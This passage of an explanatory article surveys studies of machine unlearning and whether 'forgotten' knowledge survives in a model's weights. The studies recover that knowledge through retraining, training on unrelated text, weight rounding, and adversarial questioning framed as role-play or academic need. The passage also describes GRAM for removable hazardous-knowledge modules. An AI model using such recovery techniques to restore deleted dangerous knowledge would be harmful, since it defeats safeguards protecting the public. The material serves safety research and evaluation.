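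The main exception also involved the birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught them to a model in a short extra round of training and then made it unlearn them. Retraining still recovered many of them after RMU, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so those two methods seem to have either deleted most of the birthdays or hidden them in a way that this test can't detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of training is easier to undo. If so, tests with invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is. But steering recovered many facts about TOFU's invented authors after gradient ascent, so facts learned in a short round of training can also survive unlearning.

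The researchers also checked whether the test can find facts that are certainly still in the model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, froze those layers, and applied the unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on similar ones meant to be kept. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when they are blocked for some people but not for very similar ones.

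Retraining can fail to reveal facts that are still in the network if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part, because retraining on some facts would then remove only the blocks on those facts. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which researchers can't easily split into independent parts.

### Harmless text and rounded weights

Some facts return even when the retraining includes none of the forgotten material. In 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues revived forgotten knowledge in unlearned models by retraining them on small amounts of loosely related text. Researchers call this *benign relearning* when the text itself is harmless. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on even unrelated text almost completely restored the earlier performance of models unlearned with RMU or LLMU. The answers must still have been in the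 weights, as in the August 2026 test, where mathematics problems revived biology answers.

Unrelated text may work because the block relies on a delicate adjustment of weights that the model also uses for other things, so almost any further training disrupts it.

Rounding the weights can bring facts back without any training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which forgotten knowledge returned after such rounding. Developers often round weights so that they can store them with fewer bits and save memory. With four bits, for example, a weight can take only 16 values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both numbers round to 0.3, so the rounding cancels the change. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, which would explain why rounding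 can undo the changes.

A rounding rule contains no information about the forgotten facts, so it can't insert them. But failing to recover facts by rounding is weak evidence that they were deleted. Xu and colleagues found that retraining recovered knowledge in models whose general performance had collapsed, although rounding, clever prompts and worked examples all failed.

### When retraining fails

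Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied when unlearning can be reversed. They classified each case by whether the model's other abilities collapsed along with the forgotten material and whether retraining brought that material back. Ideally, the model forgets the material permanently and keeps its other abilities.

One set of experiments used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on the model Yi-6B, covering scientific abstracts and computer code. The model was then briefly retrained on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on retained texts. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each unlearning step. The last column shows how far unlearning had moved the model's typical internal state, averaged over the layers.

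| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retained texts, unlearned | Retained texts, retrained | Shift in internal state after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 |

The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence of a surviving trace because the retraining included the forget set. Accuracy on it rose slightly above its original level, so the model probably learned some of the material anew. The retained texts are more informative because they weren't in the retraining. In the second row, accuracy on them rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so most of what the model needed to handle them must have survived in its weights. But what survived may have been general skill with such texts rather than particular facts.

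In the last row, the model failed even on texts it had just been trained on. A healthy model would have learned something from those texts even if it had never seen them before. The model was therefore broken, so we can't tell from its failure to recover whether any traces survived.

Retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance in the main experiments. Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception, WAGLE, an unlearning method that changes only the weights that most influence the forgotten material. In one run, unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. In another, unlearning lowered it to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retained texts raised it to 46.9%.

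These tests were milder than the others because neither used any of the forget set. The next step would be to retrain the WAGLE models on a tenth of the forget set and test them on the rest. Unlearning had also lowered these models' scores on retained texts by 10 to 14 percentage points. The shift in internal state was 11.8 in the second run, about the same as in the model that recovered completely. The shift can therefore predict recovery only if the retraining data are the same, as Xu and colleagues state.

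### What would a never-trained model score?

The Microsoft Research study mentioned earlier, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), used questions instead of retraining. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then applied four methods to make it forget two of the invented authors. They first measured how closely each unlearned model behaved like one trained only on the other authors. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO each scored 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765, where higher is better.

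They then had another language model ask the 40 forgotten questions in eight styles, such as role-play or claiming to need the answer for academic research. That model also rewrote the questions that failed. A third model rated how much of the right answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.2 counted as a leak. On average, the unlearned models leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

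Some of these leaks certainly come from surviving traces, because two of the answers are not plausible guesses. The NPO model reproduced, almost word for word, a sentence about how one author's writing reflected "his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise". The AltPO model generated the correct answer that the other author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

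Other leaks are much easier to explain without a stored trace. A model that was never trained on facts about one of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, could guess from his name that he was born in Kuwait City. The rating model also made mistakes. It gave a rating of 0.739 to an unlearned model's reply that his parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. In a manual check of ten replies, two wrong answers had counted as leaks and one right answer had not. Rewriting the questions that failed also gives a model more chances to guess right.

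The study doesn't give a leak rate for a model that was never trained on these authors. Call that rate c. The share of the knowledge that survived in the NPO model, which leaked least, would then be roughly

(72.8 − c) / (87.5 − c)

If c were 10%, this would be 81%, but if c were 70%, it would be 16%. The missing control would take little extra compute, because the first score already requires a model trained without the forgotten authors.

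Guessable questions don't seem to explain all the leaks. If they did, the same questions should have leaked under every unlearning method, but the correlation between the ratings for any two methods was never higher than 0.29. Errors by the rating model would also lower that correlation, though. Plain questions in seven other languages leaked in only 2.95% of cases, by a different measure based on word overlap. Within each language the rates were almost identical for all four methods, so these few leaks may well have been guesses.

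In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) include the missing control for image classifiers. They make tiny changes to forgotten pictures and show the results both to an unlearned classifier and to one retrained without those pictures. If the unlearned classifier still recognises altered versions that the retrained one does not, they call this residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they found it for more than 7% of the forgotten pictures. The figure isn't comparable with Gupta and colleagues' leak rates, but it accounts for what a classifier can recognise without having seen the pictures.

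### Training a model so that knowledge can be removed

The surest way to keep a trace out of the weights is to leave the material out of the training data. Anthropic has tested this *data filtering* for information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But a developer who wants versions of a model with and without knowledge of advanced virology has to train two models.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), an alternative the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. On ordinary text, the model learns in the usual way. On virology text, it can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module's weights change. After training, the developer can delete that module or leave it in place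 for trusted users.

In the linear memory, this would mean storing the France pair in its own matrix from the start, so that deleting that matrix would leave the other pairs untouched. Selective gradient masking, an earlier technique, similarly confines sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

The researchers compared GRAM with control models whose training data had been filtered to exclude sensitive subjects. In one experiment, these subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as effectively as filtering did, without making the model worse at other things. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

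They then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on a small amount of text about the subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but a conventionally unlearned model regained the knowledge easily. The announcement doesn't include the number of examples or training steps each model needed.

The unlearning studies used only small amounts of retraining. Deeb and Roger's models recovered most of their accuracy after training on 628 questions about other facts, Xu and colleagues needed only a tenth of the forget set, and Doshi and Stickland used no material on the subject at all. But enough training will teach a subject to any healthy network, so the useful measure is how much less retraining a model needs than one that never learned the subject. By that standard, GRAM came close to removing the knowledge.

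Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. The experiments measured how well models predict text about a subject, which may differ from how well they can carry out harmful tasks. Some sensitive knowledge may be too closely connected with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate the two.

GRAM has to be part of the original training, so it can't help with existing models. For those, how far unlearning moves the weights may indicate whether forgotten material will return. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) reports that *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025) relates this distance to how readily the material returns when the model trains on retained data.

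Dolgova and colleagues' own results suggest that distance from the original model isn't enough. They compared eight unlearning methods for image classifiers with retraining from scratch. Some methods moved the model's internal features far from the original without bringing them closer to those of a retrained model. The larger the mismatch between the unlearned and retrained models' features, the more the two models differed after both had relearned part of the forgotten data.

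They also prove that a single training step can reveal a difference between two models whose outputs are identical. Suppose a network's output is wφ, where φ is an internal feature and w is the weight that connects it to the output. For a forgotten picture, φ is 0 in the retrained model and 1 in the unlearned model, but unlearning has set w to 0, so both models output 0. A training step on that picture changes w in proportion to φ, so the unlearned model's output changes while the retrained model's stays at 0.

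Correcting the mismatched features generally brought the unlearned classifiers closer to classifiers retrained without the forgotten data. But Dolgova and colleagues needed several of these retrained models to identify the features, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.
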